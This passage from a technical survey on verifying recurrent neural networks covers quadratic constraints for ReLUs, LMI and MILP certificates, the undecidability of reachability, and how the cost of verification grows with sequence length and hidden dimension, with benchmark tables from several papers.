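to the usual constraint for each neuron. But the certificate still has to cover tanh, straight lines and every other function that passes through zero with slopes in this range.

A ReLU has more specific properties. For an input v, its output w is never negative, w − v is never negative, and one of the two is always zero. Multiplying these quantities across different neurons gives new constraints, such as w₁w₂ ≥ 0 and w₁(w₂ − v₂) ≥ 0. Tanh violates the first whenever v₁ and v₂ have opposite signs. With the ReLU constraints in the LMI, the bound falls to 4.017.

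These products are also nonnegative when their factors come from different steps, for example w₁ now and w₂ three steps ago. To use them, the analyst adds a filter that stores past values, as described earlier, which also makes the storage function more flexible. The storage function is still quadratic in the stored values, but because these include ReLU outputs, it is piecewise quadratic in the earlier state that produced them. With a window of four steps, the bound is 1.136. A longer window cannot make the best bound worse, because the solver can give the additional constraints zero weight.

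A specific input shows how tight the bound of 1.136 is. If d₂ is 0.21 at the first step, d₁ is 1 at the second, and everything else is zero, the output is 1.0441 at the second step and 0 at all others, which gives a gain of about 1.02. The true gain therefore lies between 1.02 and 1.136, and the first bound of 14.22 was at least 12 times the true gain.

The upper row of the table stops improving at 1.698. The activation w = v satisfies the slope condition and makes the network a linear system, which amplifies inputs by up to 1.698 when they oscillate with a period of about 17 steps. A certificate that covers all activations with slopes between 0 and 1 therefore cannot go below 1.698, whatever window it uses. The rest of the improvement has to come from properties specific to the ReLU.

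Vahedi Noori and colleagues also tried grouping several steps into one large step and applying the one-step constraints to the group. With groups of four, the ReLU bound was 2.357. This bound is weaker because the groups don't overlap, so no constraint connects the end of one group to the start of the next.

### How precisely quadratic constraints can describe a ReLU

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes all the quadratic constraints that could be added for a single step. A layer of n ReLUs has 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and the layer is linear within each pattern. A quadratic constraint is valid exactly when it holds within every pattern, so checking one constraint means checking 2ⁿ conditions. Each condition requires a certain matrix M to be *copositive*, meaning that xᵀMx ≥ 0 for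 every vector x with no negative entries.

For a layer of two or more neurons, only the ReLU and the flipped ReLU, −ReLU(−v), satisfy the complete set. The flipped ReLU keeps negative inputs and sets positive ones to zero. No quadratic constraint can exclude it, because a quadratic expression keeps its value when all its variables change sign.

This ambiguity doesn't loosen a gain bound on a network without biases. Reversing the signs of all inputs turns every run of the ReLU network into a run of the flipped network with the same energies, so the two have the same gain. But these constraints alone can't prove that the fading unit's output is never negative, because its flipped counterpart also satisfies them and its output is never positive.

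Copositivity is hard to check, so in practice a stricter condition that a semidefinite solver can handle replaces it. This brings back some conservatism, so the method doesn't get the full benefit of the complete set.

### Constraints that fail for differences

As noted earlier, some constraints that link neurons fail for the difference between two trajectories. An error in the literature shows how easily one can overlook this. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a semidefinite program that bounds the sensitivity of feed-forward networks. The most accurate version took the constraint linking two neurons and replaced every value with a difference:

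(Δw₁ − Δw₂)((Δv₁ − Δw₁) − (Δv₂ − Δw₂)) ≥ 0.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two ReLUs. In one copy, the neurons receive 0 and 1 and output 0 and 1. In the other, they receive −1.5 and 0 and output 0 and 0. The input differences are 1.5 and 1 and the output differences are 0 and 1, so the left side of the inequality is (0 − 1)(1.5 − 0) = −1.5.

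The original constraint is valid because the two neurons give two points on the same graph. Differences don't lie on a single graph, because an input difference of 1 can produce any output difference from 0 to 1, depending on the neuron's starting input, and two neurons may have different starting inputs. Revay and colleagues leave these constraints out of their incremental proofs for this reason.

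The mistake leads to false guarantees. Pauli and colleagues consider the network

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5,

which resembles a cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its slope reaches about 0.93 in size, yet the flawed program accepts every positive sensitivity bound, however small. Written as a network, f is the difference between two neurons that receive −x + 1 and −x − 1. Any change in x changes both of their inputs equally, so Δv₁ = Δv₂, and the false constraint becomes −(Δw₁ − Δw₂)² ≥ 0. This forces the two output differences to be equal, and f would have to be constant.

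Using only the separate slope constraint for each neuron makes the program sound again. Vahedi Noori and colleagues conjectured at first that no other incremental constraints for the ReLU existed, but they then found examples in which others gave a tighter bound. One new constraint is

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0.

If Δv₁ and Δv₂ have the same sign, Δw₁Δw₂ can't be negative and the inequality is clear. If they have opposite signs, Δw₁Δw₂ is at least Δv₁Δv₂, because no output difference is larger in magnitude than its input difference. The left side is then at least Δv₁² + Δv₂². The argument uses only the slope condition, so the constraint also holds for tanh. A complete incremental set also exists, but checking membership takes 4ⁿ copositivity conditions, one for each pair of activation patterns.

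### A rectangle inside an ellipse

The shape of a certificate can cause a loss even if there are no activation functions to approximate. Take the linear system

x₁' = 2x₂,  x₂' = x₁/4,

started anywhere with |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1/2. The claim to prove is that |x₁| never exceeds 1.

Over two steps, x₁ becomes 2 × x₁/4 = x₁/2, so k-induction with k = 2 easily proves the claim. At the start |x₁| is at most 1, and one step later it is |2x₂|, which is also at most 1. For the induction step, if the claim holds at two consecutive steps, then at the next step |x₁| is half its value at the first of them, so it is at most 1/2. This completes the proof, and the bound is exact. Ordinary induction fails because the state x₁ = 0, x₂ = 5 satisfies the claim but leads to x₁ = 10.

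Now try an invariant ellipse centred at zero,

ax₁² + 2bx₁x₂ + cx₂² ≤ 1.

It must contain the starting corners (1, 1/2) and (1, −1/2), so a + c/4 + b ≤ 1 and a + c/4 − b ≤ 1. Averaging these inequalities gives a + c/4 ≤ 1.

The system must also never leave the ellipse. The point (0, 1/√c) lies on the boundary and moves to (2/√c, 0) in one step. This point is in the ellipse only if 4a/c ≤ 1, so c must be at least 4a. Then a + c/4 is at least 2a, so a ≤ 1/2. The ellipse contains the point (1/√a, 0), where x₁ is therefore at least √2.

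So no ellipse of this kind can prove a bound better than √2, or about 1.414. The ellipse x₁²/2 + 2x₂² ≤ 1 achieves this bound. It passes through the four starting corners, and one step changes the left side to x₁²/8 + 2x₂², which is no larger than before.

The loss can be much worse in higher dimensions. Suppose the starting states fill the box where each of n components has absolute value at most 1. By the same averaging over corners, any ellipsoid centred at zero that contains the box extends to at least √n along one coordinate axis. With 100 components, it extends to at least 10, even if the true states never leave the box.

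A certificate of a different shape avoids the problem in the two-dimensional example. The starting rectangle is itself invariant, since |2x₂| ≤ 1 and |x₁/4| ≤ 1/4 inside it. The corresponding Lyapunov function, the larger of |x₁| and 2|x₂|, never increases. The semidefinite programs described earlier can't find this function because it isn't quadratic, but a MILP solver could check it in one step.

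### Claims about inputs that never occur

Some LMIs lose nothing on the claim they are meant to prove. Gokhale and colleagues derive conditions for contraction of continuous-time networks of the form

ẋ = −x + σ(Wx + u),

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. If W is symmetric and its largest eigenvalue α lies between 0 and 1, the LMI certifies that the gap between two copies shrinks at the rate 1 − α. No better rate is possible for the whole class of activations. It includes σ(v) = v, which makes the gap shrink at exactly 1 − α in the slowest direction.

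For one neuron with W = −3, the same approach shows why the analyst should use the fact that activations never decrease. If slopes lie between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks at a rate between 1 and 4. If the analyst allows slopes down to −1, the class includes an activation that makes the gap grow at rate 2, so no certificate can exist for that class.

Gokhale and colleagues also give a network with two neurons for which no fixed matrix P can prove contraction. With ReLU activations, its equations are

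ẋ₁ = −x₁ + ReLU(4x₂ + u₁),  ẋ₂ = −x₂ + ReLU(−4x₁ + u₂).

When only the first neuron is active, a gap in x₂ feeds into x₁, so P has to weight x₂ more than four times as heavily as x₁. When only the second is active, P has to weight x₁ more than four times as heavily as x₂, so no matrix P satisfies both requirements.

The LMI fails here because the network isn't contracting, not because the test is too conservative. If the inputs activate the neurons in turn for one unit of time each, a small gap between two copies of the network can grow by a factor of about 1.9 over each full cycle. Under constant inputs, every trajectory converges, because the network has a single equilibrium and areas in the state plane shrink everywhere, which rules out cycles. An engineer whose application has constant inputs would like a proof of that convergence, but contraction can't provide it because it must hold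 for all inputs.

A more extreme case is the network of Hosseini and colleagues whose output is always 0 for inputs between 0 and 1:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z' = ReLU(z + y₁ − y₂)

with z = 0 at the start. Now apply the input (−1, 0) once, followed by zeros. The first step gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so z becomes 1. After that y₁ and y₂ are both 0, and z stays at 1 forever. A single input of energy 1 produces an output of unlimited energy, and therefore no finite gain exists over all real inputs. A gain bound that covers all inputs can say nothing about this network, even though its behaviour in use could hardly be simpler.

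### What solvers lose

A MILP solver finds the always-zero network's true maximum at any fixed horizon. Apart from rounding errors, the same holds for every ReLU network with linear input constraints. The solver may run out of time, but the MILP encodes the original problem without approximation.

Bound propagation is faster and less accurate. With intervals, the limit on z rises by 1 per step and reaches 3 after three steps. Linear bounds do better because they keep track of the shared inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, y₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The lowest straight line above y₁ is 0.5(x₂ − x₁ + 1). The difference y₁ − y₂ is therefore at most

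0.5(x₂ − x₁ + 1) − (x₁ + x₂) = 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂,

which is at most 0.5. The limit on z now rises by 0.5 per step and reaches 1.5 after three steps. This is enough to prove that z is at most 2 at that point, but not from the fifth step on. Both methods have an error that grows in proportion to the horizon, while the true output doesn't change.

An invariant removes the growth if it has the right form. For this network, z = 0 works because a solver can confirm in one step that allowed inputs keep z at 0, and the result holds for all time. The loss returns if a template forces the invariant into an unsuitable form. RnnVerify's template, m ≤ α(t − 1), was exact for the memory m of the summing unit, which can grow by the same amount at every step. For the fading unit, h' = ReLU(0.5h + u) with inputs of size at most 1, the smallest α that passes the step case is 1. The resulting bound on the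 output at step t is 0.5(t − 1) + 1, which gives 3 at step 5, where the true maximum is 1.9375, and 10.5 at step 20, where the true maximum is still below 2. The constant limit m ≤ 2 would be nearly exact, but it doesn't fit the template.

### Training networks that are easy to certify

In response to these examples, control theorists argue that a designer who trains only networks that already have a certificate doesn't need a method that works well on arbitrary ones. The approximation then reduces the accuracy of the fit instead of making proofs fail, and the designer can measure that reduction.

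In the F-16 experiment, a gain bound of 10 raised the test error of recurrent equilibrium networks from 16.2% to 30.0%. A search for sensitive inputs found gains of 980 and 290 for two uncertified networks on the same task, so the bound does guarantee much lower sensitivity. The loss of accuracy also depends on how many networks the certified class excludes. Revay and colleagues compared recurrent equilibrium networks with their 2020 design, which belongs to a smaller class and had an error of 24% with contraction as the only requirement.

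Pauli and colleagues found a much smaller cost on an easier task, the recognition of handwritten digits, with a feed-forward network of 50 hidden neurons:

| Training method | Certified sensitivity bound | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6 | 96.65% | 56 seconds |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 9.49 | 90.58% | 57 seconds |
| Penalty on the certified bound | 8.74 | 96.45% | 2,566 seconds |

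Penalising the weights and penalising the certified bound led to similar bounds, but the weight penalty lowered accuracy by six percentage points and the bound penalty by only 0.2. The weight penalty discourages large weights whether or not they make the network sensitive. Training with the bound penalty took about 45 times as long, because each round requires solving a semidefinite program.

Gokhale and colleagues report a further improvement from a larger certified class. With data augmentation, their contracting classifier reached 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 134,000 parameters, while an earlier certified design used 854,000 to reach 82.0%. But the new classifier's weights also vary with the input image, so the larger class may not account for the whole gain.

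Because the loss in accuracy varies widely between tasks and designs, a paper that certifies a network by construction should also report the error of an uncertified network of the same size. Without that comparison, a tight bound may only mean that the network has learned very little. Certification by construction also can't be used on a network that is already deployed and can't be retrained.

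## How cost grows with sequence length

The size of an LMI doesn't depend on sequence length, so finding a certificate takes the same amount of computation whether the network runs for five steps or five million. Linking several consecutive steps, as in the four-step window of Vahedi Noori and colleagues, makes the semidefinite program larger. The analyst chooses that window for accuracy, and the result covers sequences of every length. A certificate can still become less useful as sequences get longer; the margin needed to guarantee an unchanged label grew with the square root of the number of steps.

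An unrolled query grows with every step. A network with 64 recurrent ReLUs needs up to 64 binary variables for one step and 640 for ten, which allows up to 2^640 combinations of active and inactive neurons. Solvers rule out most of these without checking each one, so the count alone doesn't establish how much computation is unavoidable.

### Four numbers are enough for the worst case

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study recurrent networks whose state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1. The network receives no input after the start. Each step passes the state through a fixed stack of ReLU layers, none wider than four neurons. The question is whether any state in a given starting box leads to a given target box, which might contain the unsafe states. The difficulty depends on how the query limits the number of steps:

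| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| written in unary | NP-complete |
| written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

A limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 marks to write in unary and ten digits in binary. With a unary limit, the query is at least as long as the run it describes, so a computer can check a proposed starting state in polynomial time by running the network, though finding such a state is harder. With a binary limit, twenty digits can specify a million steps, and even checking one starting state can take time exponential in the length of the query. No algorithm can solve every instance of an NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time. With no limit, no algorithm can answer every query.

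The proof makes the network imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The tape has to fit into the state, so Bournez and colleagues write it as the digits of a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for a 1. For example, the tape 1, 0, 1 becomes

x = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

A tape that begins with 0 gives a number between 0.25 and 0.5, and one that begins with 1 gives a number between 0.75 and 1. The gap is necessary because the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. Two ReLUs can read the first symbol as

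b = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3),

which is 0 on the lower range and 1 on the upper one. The network then removes this symbol by replacing x with 4x − 1 − 2b. In the example, b is 1 and the new x is 0.4375, which encodes the remaining tape 0, 1. Every such shift multiplies the stored number by 4.

One component of the network's state holds the tape to the left of the machine's reading head, another holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and a third is scratch space. If the target box corresponds to the machine's final state, the network reaches the target exactly when the machine stops. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

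Most numbers in the starting box don't encode any tape. At x = 0.6, for instance, the formula above gives b = 0.4, which is neither symbol. A run from such a state could reach the target by accident and make the query's answer wrong. A continuous function can't fix this by first converting every number to a valid tape, because any continuous function from a box to the valid encodings is constant. Bournez and colleagues instead use the fourth component to flag invalid digits. It starts at 0, rises as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit, and never falls. The target box requires it to be 0, so a run that reads an invalid digit can't reach it.

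### What the theorem rules out

No method can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish on unbounded horizons. Bollig's undecidability result already implied this for networks that read strings of arbitrary length. The new theorem shows that it also holds for networks with no input sequence and a memory of only four numbers. A single fixed network is enough to prove this, because it can simulate a universal machine, which runs any program written on its tape.

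The theorem limits certificates as much as solvers. Suppose every safe network had a certificate in some format that a computer can check. One program could then run the network step by step while another tried every possible certificate. Either the run would reach the target or the search would find a valid certificate, so together they would always determine whether the network is safe. The theorem rules this out, so in any such format some safe networks have no certificate. An LMI solver can always finish only because it is incomplete, whereas k-induction may keep increasing k forever.

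Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Bournez and colleagues show that estimating the lowest output within an error below 1/4 is NP-hard when the limit on sequence length is written in unary, NEXP-hard when it is written in binary, and undecidable when there is no limit. They also extend the NP-complete case to tanh, sigmoid and other smooth activations, using networks of width six and allowing a small tolerance in the decision problem. The matching result for smooth activations with a binary limit is still open.

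The networks in the proof are unusual in that they enlarge small differences. Two tapes that differ only in their fiftieth symbol have encodings about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ apart, and the machine can read that symbol only if the network enlarges this difference until it changes the first digit. The network also enlarges errors, so an approximate imitation would fail because an error of ε grows to about 4ᵏε after k shifts.

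Bournez and colleagues therefore conjecture that non-expansive networks, which never increase the distance between two states, avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases. This construction fails for such networks because they could never make the fiftieth symbol readable, but a proof of the conjecture would have to exclude every other way of storing a computation in the state. If the conjecture is true, the non-expansive networks that control theorists build are also easier for solvers to verify. Contracting networks shrink the differences between states, which can reduce the number of time steps a solver has to check.

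A worst-case theorem gives little information about trained networks, which are not designed to simulate computers. Bournez and colleagues name another open question, closer to practice, about how the difficulty depends on the number of *unstable* neurons, which are ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative.

### Ten steps of a lunar lander

Hosseini and colleagues measured the growth on a simulated lunar lander in wind, controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. They asked whether the lander's angle stays below a given limit after exactly t steps, and stopped each run after 10,000 seconds. They compared three exact methods: the unrolling tool RNSVerify by Akintunde and colleagues, the direct MILP encoding by Hosseini and Lomuscio, and that same encoding combined with bound propagation and adaptive splitting. The times in seconds for an angle limit of 6 degrees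 were:

| Step | RNSVerify | Direct MILP | MILP with bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 7 | timeout | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 9 | timeout | 776.0 | 234.8 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Better encodings make verification much faster. At step 5, the combined method is about 170 times as fast as RNSVerify. Bound propagation alone settled the first three steps almost instantly, but its bounds were too loose for later steps, which required the MILP solver.

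Time still grows faster than the number of variables, which roughly doubles between steps 5 and 10, while the time grows 18-fold for the direct encoding and eightfold for the combined method. The combined method's time thus rises by about 50% per step, and if that continued, it would pass the 10,000-second limit at around step 18. Hosseini and colleagues describe the combined method as about an order of magnitude faster than the direct encoding at later steps, but in their own timings it is at most about four times as fast from step 4 onwards.

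The pattern is similar in another of their experiments, where two or four agents have to cover landmarks without colliding. Verification time grew almost exponentially over nine steps, even though each agent's network had only two recurrent layers of eight neurons.

### Short queries and weaker proofs

RnnVerify avoids this growth by checking an invariant on a single step. Jacoby and colleagues compared it with RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, on a small speaker-recognition network they trained with one hidden layer. For a horizon of 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished by the 24-hour limit.

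On the six larger networks, the median query took 5.39 seconds, the average 48.67 and the slowest 5,701. About 85% of the time went to checking that proposed invariants still hold after one step. The horizon does affect the MILP that chooses the invariant's slopes, which includes every step up to the limit, but that MILP covers only one layer at a time and was never the bottleneck.

RnnVerify proves fewer cases on longer sequences, but it does not take more time. It left a third of its 2,850 queries undecided, and these are concentrated at longer sequences, where its linear limits on memory are loosest. For a network with one recurrent layer of four neurons, it proved all 25 cases at eight steps, 14 at ten and 12 at twenty. With two layers of four, it proved all 25 at six steps, nine at seven and eight at twenty. The average time for this second network was 42 seconds at four steps and 8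 seconds at twenty.

### How a small error grows

Bound propagation also becomes looser with length, and the recurrent weight determines how quickly. Suppose that an enclosure adds an error of 0.01 at each step and the next step multiplies the existing error by w. After 20 steps the total is

0.01 × (1 + w + w² + … + w¹⁹).

For w = 0.5, as in the fading unit, this is 0.02 and barely grows further. For w = 1, as in the summing unit, it is 0.2 and grows steadily. For w = 2, it is more than 10,000.

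With several neurons, the error can grow even when the network shrinks every difference. Take the linear update

a' = 0.6a − 0.6b,  b' = 0.6a + 0.6b.

Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.85, so after 20 steps any difference between two states has fallen to 4% of its original size. The computed intervals widen, however, because they allow for the worst combination of a and b at every step. If a and b are each uncertain by e, then a' and b' are each assigned an uncertainty of 0.6e + 0.6e = 1.2e. After 20 steps, the computed uncertainty is 38 times as large as at the start.

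Linear bounds can avoid this loss by tracing each value back to the original inputs. Over two steps, the update above becomes a'' = −0.72b and b'' = 0.72a, so the uncertainty falls to 0.72e. However, bounding step t requires going back through t steps, so the total work grows with the square of the horizon. Replacing each unstable ReLU with straight lines also still introduces error.

### Following sets of states

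*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses *star sets* to track these dependencies without unrolling the network. A star set describes a region by a centre, several direction vectors, and linear constraints on how far one may go in each direction. Each update multiplies the centre and direction vectors by a matrix, and each new input adds more direction vectors.

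In the exact version, each unstable ReLU splits the set into one part where the neuron is active and another where it is inactive. With n hidden neurons and p outputs, there may be 2^(Tn+p) sets after T steps. Tran and colleagues tested this version on the small speaker-recognition network from the RnnVerify experiments, with changes of at most 0.01 per input component. One of the 25 inputs grew like this:

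| Steps | Star sets | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 34 | 1.21 |
| 15 | 377 | 19.17 |
| 20 | 4,181 | 377.53 |

All four counts are Fibonacci numbers, and they grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step. For ten other inputs to the same network, a single set was enough at all four lengths, and verification took at most 0.03 seconds. So the time needed for an exact proof depends less on sequence length than on how many neurons remain unstable over the sequence. At 20 steps, the method was on average about ten times as fast as RNSVerify.

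Results from the exact method also cast doubt on RnnVerify. Jacoby and colleagues reported that the small network was robust around all 25 inputs at every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the inputs at 20 steps. This may be because RnnVerify checked only whether the second-ranked speaker could overtake the first, while Tran and colleagues checked whether the predicted speaker could change at all. RNSVerify is exact and agreed with RnnVerify in the original experiment, which supports this explanation. However, Tran and colleagues found that RnnVerify still reported robustness for all 25 inputs when they raised the allowed change from 0.01 to 1. Checking which speaker wins in each counterexample could settle much of this. Until then, it would be unwise to rely on RnnVerify's proofs for this network, including the one for 180 steps.

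To prevent the number of sets from exploding, the approximate version encloses the two pieces of each unstable ReLU in a triangle and keeps a single set. The triangle is smaller if the range of the ReLU's input is narrower, so the tool can solve linear programs to find precise ranges or use quick estimates. The results for the network with two recurrent layers of four neurons show what each choice costs. Each entry gives the number of proofs out of 25 and the average time:

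| Steps | RnnVerify | Star sets, precise ranges | Star sets, quick estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 (6.05 s) | 25 (0.07 s) | 22 (0.02 s) |
| 10 | 8 (1.16 s) | 25 (4.17 s) | 14 (0.05 s) |
| 15 | 8 (1.81 s) | 25 (69.82 s) | 13 (0.14 s) |
| 20 | 8 (2.61 s) | 21 (509.02 s) | 12 (0.43 s) |

Between 5 and 20 steps, the precise version's running time rises by a factor of more than 7,000, though it still proves most of the cases it proved at 5 steps. The quick version stays fast but proves about half as many cases at 20 steps. Results vary between networks. With one recurrent layer of four neurons, the precise version proved all 25 cases at 20 steps in 0.13 seconds each, compared with 12 cases and 151 seconds for RnnVerify. With two layers of two neurons, it proved nine, while RnnVerify reported proving all 25.

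The precise version proved 2,463 of the 2,850 queries, about 28% more than the 1,918 RnnVerify proved in Tran and colleagues' rerun. The 1,918 is the sum of their counts for individual networks and lengths, and it nearly matches the 1,919 that Jacoby and colleagues reported. Tran and colleagues give the total as 2,191, which would make the improvement 12%. The comparison may understate the improvement, since keeping the label unchanged against every other speaker is a stricter requirement than RnnVerify's.

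### Spending a fixed budget on the worst errors

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the reachable set exactly with a single *hybrid zonotope*, a set whose description includes variables that must be −1 or 1. Each unstable ReLU adds one such variable, four continuous variables and three equations. The description therefore grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs up to the chosen step, while a list of star sets can double with each one. However, a solver may still have to search through the combinations of −1 and 1 values to check whether the set intersects an unsafe region.

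Their description links each starting state to the state it leads to, so one can also use it backwards to compute which starting states lead to a given set of unsafe states.

To limit computation, the user sets a maximum number of binary variables. For each unstable ReLU with an input between L and U, the method computes the area of the enclosing triangle, −LU/2. A range from −1 to 1 gives 0.5, and a range from −0.1 to 1 gives 0.05. The method ranks the neurons from all layers and time steps together, treats those with the largest triangles exactly, and uses the triangles for the rest. Raising the maximum never makes the result less precise, and the result is exact once the maximum covers every unstable ReLU. With a fixed maximum, more neurons usually get only a triangle as the horizon grows.

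Lin and Hong also refine only a limited number of neurons, choosing them by influence on the output instead of area. They estimate how much each unstable neuron contributes to the score of the correct class and select up to five of the most influential. They then split these neurons one at a time, starting with the earliest step. For a ReLU, they split at zero, as in their two-step example. In their LSTM experiments, where the activations are tanh and sigmoid, they look for the split point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines. Splitting five neurons in every branch takes 31 splits, the most they allow.

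In their experiments, Lin and Hong increase the allowed input change in steps of 0.001 until ordinary bound propagation fails, then test whether splitting can recover the proof at that size. They turned CIFAR-10 images into sequences of different lengths and tested 50 images per network. With 64 hidden neurons, bound propagation eventually failed on all 50, and splitting recovered this many:

| Steps | ReLU | Tanh |
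|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 30 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 |
| 24 | 12 | 11 |
| 32 | 12 | 4 |

The decline occurs because the budget stays the same while more steps contribute error, so each split removes a smaller share of the total. The same decline appears in LSTMs with eight hidden neurons, where splitting recovered 38 of 49 failed proofs at two steps and 15 of 50 at seven. A recovered proof may extend the certified input change by only 0.001, so these counts measure how often splitting helps, not how much. A larger budget would recover more proofs, but each level of splitting can double the number of branches.

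## How cost grows with hidden dimension

The computation needed to find a certificate depends on the size of the hidden state but not on sequence length. A network with n hidden components needs a symmetric n × n matrix P for its storage function, so the solver must compute n(n + 1)/2 numbers, which is 2,080 for n = 64 and 500,500 for n = 1,000. The weights on the neurons' slope conditions add only one number per neuron.

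### Time and memory for a full matrix P

Most semidefinite solvers use interior-point methods, which improve a candidate solution in a few dozen rounds called Newton steps. Each round solves a system of linear equations with one equation per unknown. For N unknowns, the system's matrix has N² entries, and solving it takes about N³/3 multiplications. Since N is roughly n²/2, memory grows as n⁴ and time as n⁶. Gramlich, Holicki and colleagues (2023), in *A structure exploiting SDP solver for robust controller synthesis*, give the same n⁶ for off-the-shelf solvers. With eight bytes per entry and a computer that does a trillion multiplications per second, the figures are:

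| Hidden dimension | Unknowns in P | Memory | Time per Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,080 | 35 MB | 3 milliseconds |
| 300 | 45,150 | 16 GB | 31 seconds |
| 600 | 180,300 | 260 GB | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 2 TB | 12 hours |

A general-purpose solver can handle just under 300 hidden components on a 16 GB laptop and just under 600 on a 256 GB workstation.

Gramlich and colleagues reduce the computation by not searching over P. Once the other unknowns are fixed, a standard matrix equation, the Riccati equation, gives an upper limit on every P that satisfies the main inequality. If any such P is positive definite, the upper limit is too, so the solver can test that one matrix and search only over the other unknowns. Specialised solvers of this kind need about n³ operations per Newton step. They save the most computation when there are few other unknowns, but a plain recurrent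 network has one per neuron. Gramlich and colleagues work in continuous time and mention sensitivity bounds for recurrent networks as an example of a large problem.

First-order solvers avoid the Newton system by taking many steps that each take little computation, but they still have to store large matrices. *Accelerated first-order methods for a class of semidefinite programs* (2022) reports tests on a different kind of problem, with matrices of about 10,000 rows. SCS, a general first-order solver, used over 70 GB of memory and did not finish one step within 10,000 seconds.

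Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi (2019), in *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming*, recommend one family of first-order methods when the user can tolerate slightly violated constraints. Such violations aren't acceptable in a certificate, because a matrix that slightly violates the LMI proves nothing. The user would have to solve the LMI with an added margin and then check that the result satisfies the original LMI.

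### Simpler storage functions

A diagonal P has n unknowns instead of n(n + 1)/2, so 1,000 hidden components are no problem for the Newton system. But a diagonal P only adds up squared differences, one per neuron, and cannot represent differences that cancel. Take the network

a' = ReLU(0.7a + 0.7b + u₁),  b' = ReLU(−0.7a − 0.7b + u₂).

Both neurons depend on the old state only through a + b. Let s be the difference in a + b between two copies of the network that receive the same inputs. After one step, the difference in a (Δa) lies between 0 and 0.7s and the difference in b (Δb) lies between 0 and −0.7s, so the new |s| is at most 0.7 times the old one. The storage function s² + 0.1(Δa² + Δb²) therefore falls to at most 0.59 times its previous value at every step, and the network is contracting.

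No diagonal P can prove this. If the inputs are large enough to keep both neurons active, the difference (1, 1) becomes (1.4, −1.4). Any weighted sum of the two squares then grows by a factor of 1.96.

A sparse P is a compromise that allows products of differences for only some pairs of neurons. If the nonzero entries in the LMI form a suitable pattern, the large constraint splits into several small ones on overlapping groups of states. Majumdar and colleagues describe experiments on sparse linear systems in which this made the search up to about 80 times faster when every group had fewer than 15 states. They also warn that the equations linking the groups can cancel the speedup. In a recurrent network where every neuron feeds every other, the LMI usually has no such pattern.

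The cheapest test uses no unknowns at all. If W multiplies the length of every vector by at most ρ, and ρ is below 1, the network is contracting. Writing ‖U‖ and ‖C‖ for the largest factors by which U and C can lengthen a vector, the incremental gain is at most

‖C‖ ‖U‖/(1 − ρ).

For the fading unit, this bound is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which is exact. Computing ρ takes about n³ operations. The norm test is equivalent to fixing P as the identity matrix, so it fails on some networks that a diagonal P can handle. In the earlier example a' = ReLU(0.5a + 2b), b' = ReLU(0.5b + u), W more than doubles the length of some vectors, so the norm test fails, but the diagonal storage function Δa² + 10Δb² proves contraction.

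### Deep networks in a feedback loop

In September 2026 Wang and colleagues published a method that removes a different source of computational growth, the number of layers. They analyse a feed-forward network in a feedback loop, as in the docking example. Their full LMI has one block for the machine and one for every layer, so its size grows with the total number of neurons. The small-gain test, the simpler proof from that example, uses a single sensitivity (Lipschitz) bound for the network, and the size of its LMI depends only on the machine and the width of the last layer.

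The new method describes the network by a quadratic inequality between differences in its inputs and differences in its outputs. A sensitivity bound is one such inequality, but it treats all directions alike and leaves out how particular inputs affect particular outputs. Wang and colleagues let the solver choose a more detailed inequality:

1. A fast sensitivity estimator chooses the neuron weights for every layer except the last.
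2. A recursion condenses those layers into a few small matrices.
3. The solver looks for P, the last layer's weights and most of the inequality together.
4. If that fails, the solver holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the part of the inequality that concerns the inputs. The procedure then starts another round, up to ten in all.

The LMI in step 3 depends on the machine and the widths of the last two layers. Even if all ten rounds fail, the full LMI may still have a solution.

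Wang and colleagues tested the method on a 16 GB laptop, using a simulated machine with five state variables and networks with 50 neurons per layer. The table gives the best bound on the incremental gain from each approach:

| Layers | Neurons | Full LMI | New method | Small-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
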